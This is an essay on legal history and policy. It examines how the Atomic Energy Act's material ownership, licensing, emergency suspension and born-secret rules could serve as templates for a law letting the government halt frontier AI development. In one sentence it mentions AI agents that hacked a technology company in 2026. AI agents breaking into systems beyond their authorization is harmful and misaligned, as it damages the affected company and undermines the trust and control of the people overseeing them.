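# The Atomic Energy Act's born-secret regime as a template for a power to halt frontier AI

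## The Atomic Energy Act and the idea of a power to stop AI work

The Atomic Energy Act is the United States statute that governs nuclear materials, nuclear plants and information about nuclear weapons and energy. Congress passed the first version in 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, and replaced it in 1954 with a version that is still in force, though much amended. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ownership of all material that could be used to make a bomb and nearly every plant that could produce it. The Act also put a very wide class of nuclear information under legal control, and many readers took the wording to cover facts that a private person had worked out alone.

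The Act is probably the fullest example in American law of the government keeping a whole technology out of private hands and then letting private firms in on its own terms. That makes it an obvious model for a government power to stop dangerous work on artificial intelligence, though some of its controls are better models than others.

### From voluntary silence to the 1946 Act

Scientists began nuclear secrecy in the United States before the government took any interest in it. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed that neutrons split the uranium nucleus, and within months physicists in several countries saw that a bomb might be possible. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* recounts that in February 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard began pressing colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to withhold their results, because he feared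 Nazi Germany would use them. His first attempt failed, partly because of poor communication with the French group. In April 1940 an admiral sitting in on the government's uranium committee suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. By June the physicist Gregory Breit was running a committee that reviewed fission papers before journals printed them.

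One of the withheld papers reported that carbon absorbs few neutrons, so graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist thinks the German program might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American figure. This is about as good a case for scientific secrecy as history offers, though the benefit depended on the Germans' mistake. The secrecy also did not slow the American work, which went ahead with graphite.

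The Army took charge of the bomb effort in June 1942 and ran it as the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves. Groves insisted that each person know only what their job required, and for the first time such rules bound large numbers of employees of private companies and universities. In Quist's view, this made peacetime controls seem less strange to scientists than they would have before the war.

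In October 1945 President Truman asked Congress to act quickly, saying the bomb involved "forces of nature too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts". He first supported the May-Johnson bill, named after its sponsors, which grew out of a draft by the Interim Committee, a wartime advisory group, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). The bill would have given a commission of military and civilian experts authority over all forms of atomic energy and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison, according to Garisto's *December 1945* (2021). Groves testified for it. Enrico Fermi found it acceptable, as did Robert Oppenheimer, with some misgivings, but Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records complaints from many scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories.

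The scientists objected to secrecy as well as military control. They argued that there was "no secret to be kept" because Soviet physicists could discover the same facts of nature, so secrecy would gain a little time but do serious harm to American science. Wellerstein's *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012) describes this campaign as one of the first major attempts by American scientists to lobby for a specific political end. Truman dropped May-Johnson, and on December 20, 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that gave control to civilians and favored open research. According to a Department of Energy account, Groves thought the new bill was too weak on security.

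McMahon's draft tried to restrict "related technical information" while leaving "basic scientific information" free, but Congress found that line hard to draw. News of the first Soviet atomic spy ring then hardened opinion. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, dates the news to February 1946, while hearings on the bill were still under way. Legislators also doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 gave enough protection. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the final text dropped the distinction between scientific and technical information and covered "all data" in several broad fields, and late changes added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets. Although the scientists won civilian control, they lost much of the argument about openness. Atomic Archive dates the Senate's approval of the bill to June 1 and the House's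 to July 20. Truman signed it on August 1.

### Why Congress let industry in

The 1946 Act left no room for commercial nuclear power. Congress reversed course in 1954, mainly because officials worried that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first, according to Walker and Wellock (2010) in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of power would drift toward the Soviet Union if it won. The need for electricity mattered less, since forecasts in the early 1950s gave atomic power an important role eventually but did not suggest that the country needed power reactors soon. Officials also wanted to show that a technology then producing hydrogen bombs could do some good, which was the theme of President Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations in December 1953.

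At congressional hearings in 1953, company spokesmen made a more practical complaint, that they could make no industrial progress without better access to technical data. The AEC had let some firms join study teams since 1951, but otherwise private individuals could generally see restricted information only for defense work. The 1954 Act met much of this complaint. It allowed private firms to build and run reactors under license, and it made the growth of a commercial industry a national goal. In 1946 Congress had treated helping other countries with reactors as helping them with bombs, but in 1954, Quist writes, it accepted that risk and relied on safeguards against diversion to weapons.

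Fear of a rival helped close the atomic energy field in 1946 and open it in 1954. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that President Trump has made a related argument about AI, warning that burdensome regulation could cause the United States to lose the technology race. That argument would probably return after a halt power was enacted, and the nuclear record suggests that it can succeed within a decade.

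In the 1954 revision, Congress replaced the government monopoly over plants with licensing. It changed the rules on information less, making declassification easier but keeping almost the same definition and the same basic structure.

### Control of work and control of knowledge

The Act contains two kinds of control, and discussions of it as a model for AI can easily run them together.

Control of work applies to plants, materials and activities. Under the 1946 Act, a private person could not produce bomb material outside narrow research exceptions, possess it without the AEC's authorization, or, in general, use atomic energy without a license. Anyone without permission had to stop, regardless of what they knew or intended to say about the work.

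The Act controls knowledge by restricting what people tell one another. It calls protected nuclear information Restricted Data, and information that fits the definition is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, without any official decision and regardless of who produced it. Lawyers and historians call this "born secret" or "born classified". The Act forbids passing Restricted Data to people without authority to receive it but, as Quist points out, does not forbid generating it. A physicist who works out a weapon design using only published papers commits no offense by doing so, but risks breaking the law by showing it to somebody.

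Only controls on the work itself can stop it directly. A secrecy rule can leave a laboratory free to work at full speed, much as American reactor research continued after physicists stopped publishing their results in 1940.

Secrecy can still obstruct work indirectly, because a firm may find it hard to continue if it is barred from discussing its results with uncleared engineers, investors or customers. A George Washington Law Review article, reprinted in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), considered whether the government could go further and impose its security-clearance rules on privately developed nuclear information. A company would then need a government access permit to continue, and could lose its information if officials withdrew the permit. The article concluded that Congress had never granted that power over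 people with no tie to the government. In the 1960s the AEC asked four companies to give up private research on uranium centrifuges, and they complied, but their voluntary compliance is weak evidence that the AEC could legally have forced them to stop.

The Act gave the government more power to stop production and use than to stop experiments. Congress exempted research and development from several of the 1946 licensing requirements, and even the ban on private atomic weapons came with a statement that it did not prohibit research on military weapons. This distinction is hard to apply to AI, where running an experiment often means producing the system.

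### What a halt order would have to stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Each system is built around a model, which consists largely of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions or more, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer sets the weights in a training run, a large computation that adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well on its training data and tasks. A run usually uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Legislators who want to single out the largest runs often use a compute threshold, a number of training operations (such as 10^26) above which a rule applies.

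A training run produces a file that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make but costs very little to copy. Plutonium is also hard to make, but nobody can duplicate it or send it over the internet.

Halt authority here means a legal power to order a private developer to stop training, running or releasing an AI system. A halt order is a single use of that power against a named developer or system. What the order would have to cover depends on where the danger lies.

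Training a frontier model is the part of AI work that most resembles nuclear production. It takes a large facility, a great deal of electricity and a long time, and officials can identify the site. Shutting down the chips stops a training run, but developers save partly trained weights along the way, so an order that covered only further training would leave a usable model on the company's disks.

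Internal use is easier to overlook. A developer can use a finished model internally for months, to write software or help build the next model, before the public hears of it. A law that regulated only products on sale would not cover this use. In the nuclear comparison, using a model corresponds to operating a reactor and developing one to building a reactor, and the 1946 Act covered both.

A company that offers a model as an online service and keeps the weights on its own computers can switch the service off when ordered to. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies, so a halt order achieves little unless it comes before publication. Published weights are also hard to place in the Act's scheme, because they can be run like a machine but copied and shared like a document. Whether a court upholds an order against publishing them may depend on whether it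 treats the order as control of a dangerous article or as censorship.

The fourth target is the publication of methods, which is the clearest case of speech. A research paper explaining how to train a more capable model, or how to train the same model with less computation, could help every other developer, including those beyond the reach of American law. Stopping the author's own training run would not keep the paper from circulating. Only a control on knowledge could do that, and it would raise the hardest constitutional problems.

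### The question and the main answers

The Atomic Energy Act gave the federal government power over nuclear work. The question is whether Congress could create a comparable power over private AI developers that the courts would uphold. The government could then order a company to stop its AI work, and penalize it for refusing, even if the company had no government contract and held no government secrets. This legal question is separate from whether officials would use the power wisely and whether engineers could detect a hidden training run.

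A comparable AI statute would differ from the 1946 Act in one large way. When the AEC took over in January 1947, it inherited a government monopoly from the Manhattan Project, so the Act mostly kept private firms out of a field the government already owned. An AI statute would apply to companies that have already built the plants, trained the models and signed up the customers, and they would have property and contracts to defend in court.

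The question became pressing in the summer of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI hacked the technology company Hugging Face. In September, a departing Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and the heads of several leading developers called for slower AI development. By the middle of that month, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* listed several competing bills and proposals in Congress.

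One answer is to copy the Act's secrecy. Congress would define a class of dangerous AI knowledge, perhaps including the weights of some models, and restrict it from the moment of creation. The advantage is that the restriction would apply before any official had heard of the discovery. This knowledge is so easy to copy that a later order may come too late. But a born-secret rule would let a developer go on training and using its systems in private. Other people could also find the same facts for themselves, as the atomic scientists objected in 1945. That objection is stronger for AI because the research is spread over many companies and countries.

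Another approach is to copy the Act's licensing system and require developers to get permission before a large training run or a release. The government could halt the work by refusing, suspending or revoking that permission. Representative Ro Khanna of California moved in this direction in September 2026 when he called for a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and airplanes, according to Hindustan Times. Licensing restricts the work itself, which secrecy does not. The difficulty is defining what needs a license. The AEC could name plutonium and enriched uranium in a rule and test for them in a laboratory, whereas a count of training operations is only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

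People who would copy neither of these disagree among themselves. Some want an emergency power without a general license. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when facing an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a permanent ban on "superintelligence", under which Congress itself would decide to stop. Others see no case for forcing a slowdown. Trump dismissed the executives' calls in September and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", although he had earlier said he favored kill switches.

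## How the Act controlled nuclear materials, plants and private work

Under the 1946 Act, the government owned the dangerous nuclear material and the plants that made it, and private firms could produce the material mainly as government contractors. The 1954 Act let firms own plants under licenses that the AEC could refuse, suspend or revoke. AI developers already own their facilities, so the 1954 Act is a closer model for an AI statute. But its licensing system drew some of its strength from the eight years of government ownership that preceded it.

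### Ownership and the ban on private production

The 1946 Act covered "fissionable material". This meant plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235 (the form of uranium that splits most readily), and anything else the AEC judged capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction. Congress gave the AEC title to all of it within the United States, including material not yet made. A laboratory that lawfully produced some during privately funded research received compensation. It could keep the material if the AEC agreed, but not own it.

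Congress also made it illegal for a private person to produce fissionable material or own a plant that produced it. It exempted plants that were useful in research and that, in the AEC's opinion, could not make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Describing a large plant as a research project therefore did not exempt it, and Congress told the AEC to inspect even the exempt producers frequently. A research exemption with a ceiling on capacity would suit AI, because a developer can describe almost any training run as research.

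Private companies could still supply the skill and workforce to make the material, but only under contract and in plants that the AEC owned. Each contract had to forbid subcontracting without the AEC's permission and require the company to report on its work, accept frequent inspections and follow the AEC's security rules. The President decided at least once a year how much material these plants would make. The AI equivalent would be a developer's engineers training models in a government data center, with the President approving the amount of training.

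Researchers outside the program borrowed their material from the AEC. Congress told the AEC to distribute enough for "widespread independent research", but never enough for any one applicant to build a weapon. The AEC had to recall material from anyone who ignored its safety standards, broke its rules or used the material for a purpose not disclosed in their application. A recall could end an experiment without any order against the experiment itself, and taking back lent material is legally much simpler than closing somebody else's business.

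### Licenses for ore and for devices

Congress left uranium and thorium, which it called source material, mostly in private hands. A prospector needed no AEC license to find uranium, but once the ore had left the ground, nobody could transfer, receive or export it without one, except in amounts the AEC thought unimportant. The AEC could also demand reports on who owned, refined and shipped it, and could buy or requisition supplies. These rules let the government follow uranium from the mine onward, so it would have been hard to supply a secret plant with raw material.

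Anyone who wanted to use atomic energy, or make a device that ran on fissionable material, needed a separate AEC license, although Congress exempted research and medical therapy. When an industrial use became practical, the AEC had to report on its social, political, economic and international effects before it could issue licenses. The President sent the report to Congress with his recommendations, and the AEC then had to wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days. Longer adjournments did not count, so the wait could last well over ninety calendar days.

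Commercial use was therefore illegal until the AEC had studied it and Congress had had time to object. Few AI proposals go this far. This arrangement helps anyone worried about a new capability because it makes caution the default and gives officials time to make their case, but it also delays useful applications. Even after granting a license, the AEC could revoke it at any time, under procedures it wrote itself.

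### Patents and compensation

The 1946 Act ended patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and it revoked the existing ones. If an invention had other uses, its patent gave the owner no rights over those two uses. Inventors, including those with no government contract, also had to send the AEC a complete description within sixty days of finishing the invention or first having reason to think it useful for either purpose. They didn't have to do this if they had described the invention in a patent application.

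The first rule removed much of the commercial reward for private work on bombs and bomb material, and the second helped the AEC learn who was doing such work, but neither stopped anyone from inventing. A similar reporting duty could be useful in AI even without a halt power, because officials need to know about a project before they can stop it.

Congress treated peaceful inventions less strictly. The AEC could declare a patent "affected with the public interest", and its licensees could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty, and no court could order them to stop. In 1954 Congress narrowed the outright ban on patents to inventions useful solely in weapons. It also widened the reporting duty to cover inventions useful in any production or use of atomic energy, and extended the deadline to ninety days.

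The 1946 and 1954 Acts both promised "just compensation" for property the government took, and in most cases the AEC set the amount. Under the 1946 Act, an owner who thought the amount too low could collect half of it at once and sue for the rest. The 1954 Act raised the share to three quarters. A dispute about price therefore did not have to delay the taking. That would matter for AI, because the two sides might disagree by billions of dollars about the value of an unreleased model. The courts would decide whether the Constitution required any payment for a halt, but a statute can at least let the order take effect while they decide.

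### Licensing private plants after 1954

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Congress kept government title to the material, which it renamed special nuclear material, but ended the government's monopoly on plants. Section 101 made it illegal to manufacture, acquire, possess, transfer, import or export a "production facility" or a "utilization facility" without a license. A production facility makes special nuclear material, and a utilization facility, such as a power reactor, uses it.

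The AEC decided by rule which equipment fell into these classes. The test was whether the equipment could make or use material in amounts significant to national defense, or in a way that affected public health and safety. Congress thus specified the dangers and left the technical definitions to the AEC, which could revise them as reactors changed. Adding a new substance to the list of special nuclear material was harder, requiring a finding by the AEC, the President's written consent and a thirty-day wait while the matter was before a joint committee of Congress, which could waive the wait.

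Sections 102 to 104 set out the kinds of license. The AEC could license a type of plant for commercial use only after finding in writing that it had practical value. An applicant had to show that its work justified the amount of material it would use, and agree to follow safety standards and give the AEC technical information about the work. The applicant also had to prevent anyone without AEC clearance from gaining access to Restricted Data. Commercial licenses lasted up to forty years and could be renewed. The AEC had to refuse a license to any company under foreign ownership or control, and to any applicant if it thought the license would harm national security or endanger public health.

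Section 104 of the 1954 Act covered medical reactors, research facilities and demonstration plants, and required the AEC to regulate them as lightly as safety and security allowed. The 1946 Act had exempted research from its device licenses. Under the 1954 Act, which also opened the industry to private firms, a research reactor needed a license if it was large enough to meet the AEC's definition. The 1954 approach is probably the better precedent for AI, where research and production overlap.

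The Act required separate permission to build a plant and to operate it. A company first received a construction permit with a completion date. After the company built the plant, the AEC issued an operating license if it found that the plant would run as the application and the law required and knew of no other reason to refuse. The plant's operators also needed individual licenses. An AI statute could likewise require separate permission for training and use, so that officials would make a second decision once they could test the finished model.

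Section 189 entitled any person "whose interest may be affected" to a hearing, on request, when the AEC proposed to grant, suspend, revoke or amend a license. The wording was broad enough to include opponents of a plant as well as its owner. Anyone dissatisfied with the final order could go to court. The section did not require the hearing to come before a suspension took effect, which left open the possibility of stopping a plant before hearing its owner.

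### Taking a license back

Under section 186 the AEC could revoke a license for a false statement in the application, for breaking the license terms, or for violating the Act or the AEC's rules. Even without misconduct, it could revoke a license if it learned of conditions that would have justified refusing it. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator withdraw permission if testing revealed a dangerous ability that neither the developer nor the government had expected.

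After revoking a license, the AEC could immediately take back the nuclear material. In cases "of extreme importance" to national defense or to public health and safety, Section 186(c) also let the AEC take back the material, or enter the plant and run it, before any of the usual administrative procedures. The AEC did not need a declaration from Congress, but it had to pay for its use of the plant.

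If a plant's owner lost its license, Section 188 allowed the AEC to take possession of the plant and keep it running, with compensation, when "public convenience and necessity" or the AEC's own production program required it. The closest AI case would be a model that hospitals or banks had come to depend on. Officials might want to end the developer's control of the model without shutting it down immediately. They would need staff who could run it, probably the developer's own employees.

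### Section 108 and its trigger

Section 108 gives the regulator emergency powers. When Congress declares a state of war or national emergency, the regulator may suspend any license granted under the Act if it judges this necessary to the common defense and security. It may also recapture special nuclear material, order a licensed plant to operate, and send people in to recapture the material or run the plant. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency*, is almost the same as in 1954. A 1959 amendment removed a phrase that had limited recapture to material the AEC itself had distributed.

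This is the closest existing model for a halt order because the regulator could suspend one license or all of them for reasons unrelated to the licensees' conduct or any defect in their plants. A halt to frontier AI might have to work the same way, since the danger could come from a capability that several companies were about to reach, or from the speed at which they were racing each other, even if all of them were obeying every rule.

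The government could also enforce a suspension under section 108 with criminal penalties. Under the 1954 Act, a company that willfully possessed a reactor without a valid license faced a fine, or up to five years in prison for those responsible. The same penalty applied to anyone who unlawfully interfered with the recapture of material. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction as well. The section provides compensation for damage caused by recapture or government operation, but has no provision for a company's losses from a suspension alone.

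An AI statute needs a plain power to suspend licenses, like the one in section 108. Section 186(c) has some claim to be the better template, since it can work faster and needs no vote in Congress, but it belongs to a section about revoking individual licenses and authorizes the government only to take fuel and run plants. Taking the fuel stops a reactor, whereas seizing a copy of a model's weights would stop nothing if the developer had another copy.

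The weakness of section 108 is that, as worded, it lets the regulator act only after both houses of Congress have declared an emergency, and a declaration by the President is not enough. The NRC's *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency* (1956), a rule that dates from the AEC's time, repeats this requirement. After a declaration, the regulator's own leaders would have to make the decision, because the 1954 Act let the AEC delegate most of its work to staff but not its powers under section 108.

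Congress can act quickly when the facts are plain, as when it declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor. The evidence for an AI emergency might instead be a laboratory's test results, which the developer disputes and officials do not want to publish. During days of debate, a company could finish a training run or someone could copy the weights abroad. But the trigger also prevents a president or an agency from shutting down an industry alone. A drafter could keep the power to suspend and give the first decision to someone other than Congress, as the Frontier Act does with the commerce secretary.

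### Private ownership from 1964

Government ownership of the material lasted ten years longer than the monopoly on plants. In August 1964 Congress repealed the section that gave the government title to all special nuclear material, which allowed companies to own the enriched uranium in their reactors. It also repealed its 1954 finding that government ownership was essential to national security, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

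The 1964 law left the regulator's powers intact. Section 20, reprinted in the U.S. Code, provided that nothing in the law should "be deemed to diminish existing authority" to regulate the material or the plants. The 1959 amendment had already extended the emergency power of recapture to material regardless of who owned it.

The 1964 law is evidence that the government could control AI without nationalizing it. Congress allowed private ownership of dangerous nuclear material but kept the government's power to decide who could have it and what they could do with it. The evidence is limited because the government had already owned the material for eighteen years and distributed it under license, so it had a good idea of where the material was when private ownership began. No agency has a comparable record of every copy of a model's weights.

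### A plant ordered to stop

Nuclear regulators can stop a single plant without an emergency declaration. They did so in 1987 at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the Philadelphia Electric Company operated. By then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over the AEC's licensing work. On March 24, one of its regional offices received a report of operators sleeping in the control room, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). A week later the NRC ordered the company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already out of service for refueling.

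The order took effect when it was issued, as the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission noted, and its title combined a suspension with an "Order to Show Cause". The company had to stop first and argue afterwards. Victor Stello, the NRC's senior staff official, wrote the order. He later explained in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) that the NRC acted once the early phase of an investigation had confirmed the reports, without waiting for the investigation to finish.

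The legal ground for the order was that the NRC no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely (NRC 1988). The NRC also blamed management, writing in the order that the company "knew or should have known" that its operators were unwilling or unable to follow the rules (quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*). The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reports testimony that a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators had once dozed at the same time.

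The plant stayed closed for about two years. The company had to identify the causes and write a restart plan, which NRC staff reviewed. In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The fine was then the largest since Congress authorized such penalties in 1969. *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a review by the congressional audit office, GAO, judged the restart process reasonable but found that the NRC had no set rules for what it or a company should do after a shutdown, and called for criteria. Without such rules, a company cannot easily tell what would end a shutdown.

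The Peach Bottom shutdown shows that a federal regulator can stop a large private plant within days, on incomplete evidence and without a vote in Congress. The standard of reasonable assurance made this much easier, because the NRC had to prove only that it had lost confidence in the operator, not that an accident was coming. It could use that standard because the company held a license and had accepted inspection and safety rules as conditions of it. An AI developer with no license has accepted no such conditions, so the government might have to prove the danger before it could stop the work.

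The case is weaker evidence for an industry-wide halt, because the NRC closed one badly run plant and other companies could keep generating electricity. Officials could also rely on the company's record, since regulators had issued eight notices of violation against the plant since 1970, according to GAO. A first-time order against a well-run AI developer would be harder to justify on the same ground.

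### Three conditions that made the controls work

The controls on material depended on scarcity. Nobody could build a bomb or run a reactor without uranium or thorium to start from, and the raw material was hard enough to get that Congress let the AEC requisition it and guarantee prices to producers. The nearest equivalent in AI is the supply of advanced chips. Few companies can make them and a frontier training run needs thousands, so the government could track large sales much as the AEC tracked uranium. But the same chips also do ordinary commercial work, and private owners already hold large numbers of them. Better training methods can also reduce the number needed for a given result, whereas no discovery could have let a bomb-maker do without fissionable material. Scarcity therefore allows some control over training, but almost none over the use of a finished model once its weights have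 been copied outside the developer's control.

Production also took place in a few large plants. The 1954 Act names three, at Oak Ridge, Paducah and Portsmouth, and allowed the AEC to sign electricity contracts for them lasting up to twenty-five years. Such sites are hard to hide. Frontier training most resembles the nuclear case in this respect, because the largest runs need big data centers with heavy power supplies, and an inspector would know where to go. But a uranium enrichment plant has one main purpose, while a data center can train a model one week and host shopping websites the next. An AI regulator would therefore have to find out what the machines inside were doing, rather than ban a facility for what it was, as the AEC could. A developer might also divide a run among several sites. Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training it, so the number of places to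 watch would grow after each release of weights.

The third condition, which AI does not meet, was a state monopoly. The AEC inherited the government's fissionable material, weapons, plants, patents and technical information from the Manhattan Project. The compensation clause covered material, plants and patents, but not the business that firms might have built without the ban. That omission cost little because there was hardly any private industry to close. Private firms that later wanted reactors needed AEC licenses, each of which carried section 108 as a condition. Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, in The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), credit the 1954 framework with letting American firms innovate safely, and recommend similar central regulation for AI. They may be right about central regulation, but the framework began from a state monopoly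 that Congress cannot recreate for AI. Licensing would be least disruptive if it began with the next training run, before the developer has spent most of the money or has customers relying on the result.

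## How the Act made privately produced knowledge secret

Anyone who wanted to build a nuclear plant or hold nuclear material needed a license. Someone who only wrote down ideas in a notebook did not, but the born-secret rule could still cover what they wrote. As written, this is among the most drastic powers in the Act. The government has used it on private work only a few times, and usually ended up supervising the work rather than stopping it.

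### The definition of Restricted Data

Quist reprints the 1946 and 1954 wordings of the definition, along with the tests for releasing information.

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" | "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons" |
| Material | "production of fissionable material" | "production of special nuclear material" |
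| Energy | "use of fissionable material in the production of power" | "use of special nuclear material in the production of energy" |
| Test for release | publication possible without "adversely affecting the common defense and security" | publication possible "without undue risk to the common defense and security" |

In both versions, the definition covers "all data" on these subjects, except what the government has released. It sets no minimum level of importance. The 1954 version added "design", which filled an obvious gap, since the 1946 text mentioned only making and using weapons.

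The energy branch is the widest. Read literally, it covers a better way to run a commercial power station as well as anything a weapons laboratory might do. Most such information is now unrestricted only because officials declassified it.

Before the Act, the Manhattan Project had treated all its information as secret from the start. Quist writes that officials gave little thought to principles until they considered releasing some of it near the end of the war. Congress extended this wartime practice to the whole country in peacetime.

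### How a private discovery becomes secret

Suppose a chemist at a private company, using the company's money and published papers, finds a cheaper way to enrich uranium. Her results fit the definition of Restricted Data because they concern the production of special nuclear material. Unless the government has already declassified that part of the subject, the results are Restricted Data as soon as she has them, even if no official has looked at them and she has never heard of the category.

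From then on, the Act limits whom she may tell about her results. Quist notes that she could even lose the right to keep them, because she may have neither a security clearance nor an official need to know them.

Officials usually decide later whether the information fits the definition and, if it does, whether they can release it at once. Quist reads the Act as letting the government remove information from the category but not add to it. The Act does not call Restricted Data "classified", so lawyers infer that status from its rules on declassification.

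Under ordinary classification, by contrast, which rests on a presidential executive order, nothing is secret until an official decides that it should be. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a chapter of a guide to classification, lists three requirements. The information must fall in a subject the order covers, the government must be able to control it, and its disclosure must be reasonably likely to damage national security. The chemist's discovery would fail the second requirement, because the government neither owns it nor paid for it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, according to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), the government could at least claim a right to a napkin on which a private citizen had sketched a weapon.

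The automatic rule is weak in practice because the chemist may not know that her result is secret, and the government may not know that it exists. The AEC tried to address this for enrichment in a 1972 notice, which told "any person" working on isotope separation to report a process once they had shown that it worked, so that the AEC could advise them on classification. Secrecy News quotes Andrew Weston-Dawkes, a later head of classification at the Energy Department, describing "a long history" of officials approaching private researchers whose work needed review.

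The Energy Department inherited the AEC's secrecy powers in 1977. In 1998, after criticism from public interest groups, it adopted a rule that only the secretary or deputy secretary could classify privately generated information. They had to do so personally and in writing, and the department had to publish a notice each time.

This is hard to reconcile with the born-secret doctrine. If the chemist's results are Restricted Data from the start, the secretary's decision adds nothing to their legal status. If the decision is necessary, the results were not born secret. A regulation cannot override the statute, so the first reading is probably correct in law. In practice the second may matter more, because the department would find it awkward to pursue someone over information its own secretary had not yet classified.

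### Declassification and its mistakes

Section 142 of the 1954 Act required the AEC to determine "from time to time" which Restricted Data it could publish without undue risk, and to remove that data from the category. Under the 1946 test, almost any harm to national security was a reason to keep data restricted. The "undue risk" test let officials accept some harm in return for a benefit such as a commercial reactor industry. Congress also required continuous review, and it named industrial progress and public understanding as reasons for spreading nuclear information. Quist credits these changes with the release of a great deal of that information.

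For many years officials considered declassification permanent. Between 1955 and 1978 they declassified widely to encourage nuclear power, and some of what they released later proved useful to countries seeking weapons. India's 1974 nuclear explosion added to the concern. In 1981 Congress responded with section 148, which lets the Energy Department restrict certain unclassified nuclear information, including some declassified weapons information. The department's rules limit this power to government information and exempt documents already in wide circulation. Since 1998 the department has also claimed the power to treat new findings in a declassified subject as Restricted Data, unless they are already widely known.

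A born-secret rule therefore needs a good release system with some way to correct errors. Officials working through a large backlog will sometimes release information that should stay secret, and publication is very hard to reverse.

The 1954 Act let the AEC and the Defense Department jointly remove data that mainly concerned the military use of weapons from the Restricted Data category, so that soldiers could handle it with ordinary military clearances. This data, later named Formerly Restricted Data, is still classified. If the two agencies disagree about publishing it, the President decides.

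This arrangement also produced errors that were hard to undo. In August 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu told Congress that the group contained sensitive design information that needed stronger protection. The Act did not let him move that information back to Restricted Data, according to Secrecy News' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"*. Secrecy News' *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info* reported that the House approved an amendment to allow this in 2012.

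### Access permits for industry

A company could hardly build a reactor without Restricted Data, yet the 1954 Act contained no express provision for giving it to companies for commercial purposes. On April 20, 1955, the AEC used its administrative powers to set up an access permit program, which let a permit holder use Restricted Data on civil applications "in his business, trade or profession". Employees still needed clearances, but the AEC created a limited "L" clearance for less sensitive material, alongside the full "Q" clearance. The following year the AEC reported that requests for access were still increasing.

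The permits helped industry, but they also gave the AEC a strong hold over permit holders without the agency having to win an argument about born-secret knowledge. A company that developed its ideas alone could argue that it owed the government nothing. That argument was harder to make for a permit holder, which had cleared staff and security obligations and, having read the government's secrets, would struggle to prove which of its later ideas were its own.

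### Offenses and injunctions

Sections 224 to 227 of the 1954 Act contain the secrecy offenses. The penalty depends largely on what the offender intended or knew. The present maximum penalties are as follows.

| Section | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224(a) | Disclosing Restricted Data to anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life imprisonment and a $100,000 fine |
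| 224(b) | Disclosing Restricted Data to anyone | Reason to believe that somebody will use it for either purpose | Ten years and a $50,000 fine |
| 225 | Acquiring Restricted Data | Intent, as in 224(a) | Life imprisonment and a $100,000 fine |
| 226 | Removing, altering or destroying Restricted Data used in certain nuclear work, chiefly government-run or government-funded | Intent, as in 224(a) | Life imprisonment and a $20,000 fine |
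| 227 | Disclosure to an unauthorized person by a present or former government employee, contractor or licensee, or by their staff | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that the data is Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorized | A $12,500 fine |

A violation of section 227 is the easiest to prove, because prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant intended or expected harm to the country. But the section is aimed at people with a tie to the government or a nuclear license. If the chemist's employer has neither, prosecutors would have to use section 224 and show at least that she had reason to believe the data would be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation.

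That would be difficult if she had shown her results in confidence to an American investor. It would be easier if she had published them, because every foreign government could then read them, and the section does not require the nation to be an enemy. The criminal law is therefore a much greater threat to publication than to private development.

Section 232 lets the government act before any disclosure. If the AEC judged that a person "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation of the Act, the attorney general could ask a court for a temporary or permanent injunction, which the court could grant once the AEC had made its case. The government relied on this power in 1979, when it sued *The Progressive* magazine to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb. According to Quist, that is the only time the government has gone to court to enforce the rules on Restricted Data against a private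 party who refused to comply.

Section 232 covers every provision of the Act, so it could equally support an order against an unlicensed plant. It is a much weaker tool against research, because generating Restricted Data is not a violation.

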